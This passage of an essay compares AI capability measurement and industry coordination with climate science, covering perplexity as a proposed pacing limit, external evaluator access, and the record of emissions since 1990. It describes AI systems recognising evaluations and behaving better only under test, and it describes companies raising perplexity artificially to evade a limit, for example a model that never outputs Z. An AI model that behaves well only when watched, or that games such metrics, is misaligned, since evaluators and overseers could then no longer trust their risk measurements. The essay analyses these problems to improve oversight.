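where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results. The overlapping models do the job of Keeling's reference gases.

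Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. All three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on them, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work. Capability benchmarks also have no natural unit, whereas a part per million of carbon dioxide means the same thing every year. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmarks can rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another.

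### The search for an agreed quantity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler measure in November 2026. Developers first train a large language model to predict text, a stage known as pretraining. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by how well they do this on text they have not seen. The usual score is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ log pᵢ

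where N is the number of pieces of text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

OpenAI published scores for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. The scores, for which lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. However, the sample of code was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement.

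Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits, based on this score and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed perplexity as a shared measure on 30 November. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

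Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve and called the score an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score, but GPT-4o scored 127 for general capability and o3 scored 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but reached only 137, so a limit on the pretraining score would have stopped the weaker model first.

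Kaplan's second objection is that the score is easy to game. A company facing a limit would want a worse score, which means a higher perplexity, and it could change the training to raise perplexity without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives every Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z. It could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one.

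Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. Faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to an account of his post by the Chinese news site Ifeng Technology (2026).

The carbon dioxide level on Mauna Loa didn't depend on how anyone reported it, so Keeling could correct his whole record when he found the error in his reference gases. Perplexity, by contrast, depends on which text the testers choose and how a program divides it into pieces, which makes one company's figures hard to compare with another's. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset to test every company's models. That would be a cheap and useful way to copy climate science's calibration work, even if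 the score never became a limit.

A shared dataset would still not show what a given score means. Physicists could use Keeling's numbers to calculate roughly how much extra heat the Earth would retain. In AI, however, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score, according to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

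### Access for a limited time

AI companies could lend access to their models for a few months, as governments lent ships and aircraft to GARP. OpenAI and Anthropic tried this on a small scale in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. But they tested only models that were already public.

METR's work at Anthropic in October 2026 went further. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal version of that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. Even partial access changed their conclusions, because examples missing from the public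 version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

The same month, METR had much wider access for a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the catastrophic risk from that summer's models was low, but that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. As a result, readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the wider study.

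Unlike the countries in GARP, AI companies can lose by sharing information. When Brazil and France exchange weather observations, both get better forecasts, but an AI company that reveals how it trains a model may help its rivals catch up. Researchers still use the data from GARP's 1974 experiment in the Atlantic, whereas METR could mostly publish only its conclusions.

A closer copy would have the same evaluators take the same measurements at several companies over the same few months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. Anthropic has also proposed what they might track, including how much AI research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents. The other companies would have to admit evaluators at the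 same time, or the first to do so would bear most of the burden.

### Studying the model itself

Climate scientists use models to study the Earth, while in AI safety the models themselves are what researchers study. AI safety researchers can therefore copy a system, change one thing and run both versions, which meteorologists could never do with the atmosphere. But agreement between models is much less informative in AI safety. When many atmospheric models gave the same answer, it was some evidence about the real atmosphere, whereas thirty AI systems passing a safety test gives no assurance about any other system.

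Air also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI system may recognise a test and behave better. If it misbehaves at a rate r when it thinks a situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share a of tests, then testers observe a rate of

r(1 − a)

Suppose the observed rate of bad behaviour falls from 20 to 5 percent between one model and the next. The newer model may be four times safer, or it may be no safer but recognise three quarters of the tests and behave well in those. Running the test more often would not settle the question. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and Britain's institute disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because training had improved them or because they recognised that they were being evaluated. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that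 such recognition is more common than the company believes.

Climate scientists also had settled physics and public data, whereas companies own the leading AI systems and pay for much of the research on their safety. A foundation that car and oil companies had created paid for some of Keeling's early work, so climate science also had funders with a stake in its results. But anyone could measure the air without those companies' permission.

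AI researchers cannot wait decades for a record like Keeling's. More than thirty years passed between the planning of NCAR and the first IPCC report, whereas the change in OpenAI's perplexity trend was only nine months old when METR analysed it. The parts of climate science that moved faster are more useful to AI researchers. Jule Charney's panel did its main work in five days, and Keeling's measurements showed a rising trend within about two years.

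### Emissions since 1990

Better coordination would matter little if it did not reduce the danger. Climate science offers a test, because governments have had the IPCC's assessments since 1990. The world's annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose by two thirds between 1990 and 2025, from about 23 billion tons to about 38 billion. About half of the human-caused rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since before the industrial revolution has happened since the first report.

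One reading is that climate science failed at what mattered most, which was getting emissions cut. Governments accepted every IPCC assessment and signed treaties, but the world went on burning more coal, oil and gas. Emissions rose especially fast after 2000, when the evidence was already much stronger than in 1990. Carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of economic output fell, but they had been falling since long before the IPCC was founded.

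The other reading compares emissions with what they might have been. According to the Global Carbon Project, an international research group, total carbon dioxide emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew 1.9 percent a year in the decade before 2015 and 0.3 percent a year in the decade after. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions are about half their 1990 level. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the United Nations Environment Programme expected 3 to 3.5 °C of warming this century. Under the policies of 2025, it expected about 2.8 °C. Solar power became about 85 percent cheaper in the 2010s, partly because governments worried about the climate had subsidised it.

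Neither reading is easy to prove, because we can't observe what would have happened without the IPCC. Some of Britain's cuts came from replacing coal with cheaper gas and from the loss of heavy industry. The slower growth in world emissions also owes a lot to slower economic growth in China. The assessments probably helped governments that already wanted to act, by giving them a reason their opponents found hard to dismiss, but they could not make other governments want to act.

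In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer. Governments agreed to cut these chemicals in a 1987 treaty, without anything as elaborate as the IPCC, and the world has since ended nearly all production of the chemicals the treaty controls. This was easier than cutting fossil fuels, which almost everyone used, because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes at a bearable cost. Advanced AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell, and the money at stake is closer to that in coal and oil.
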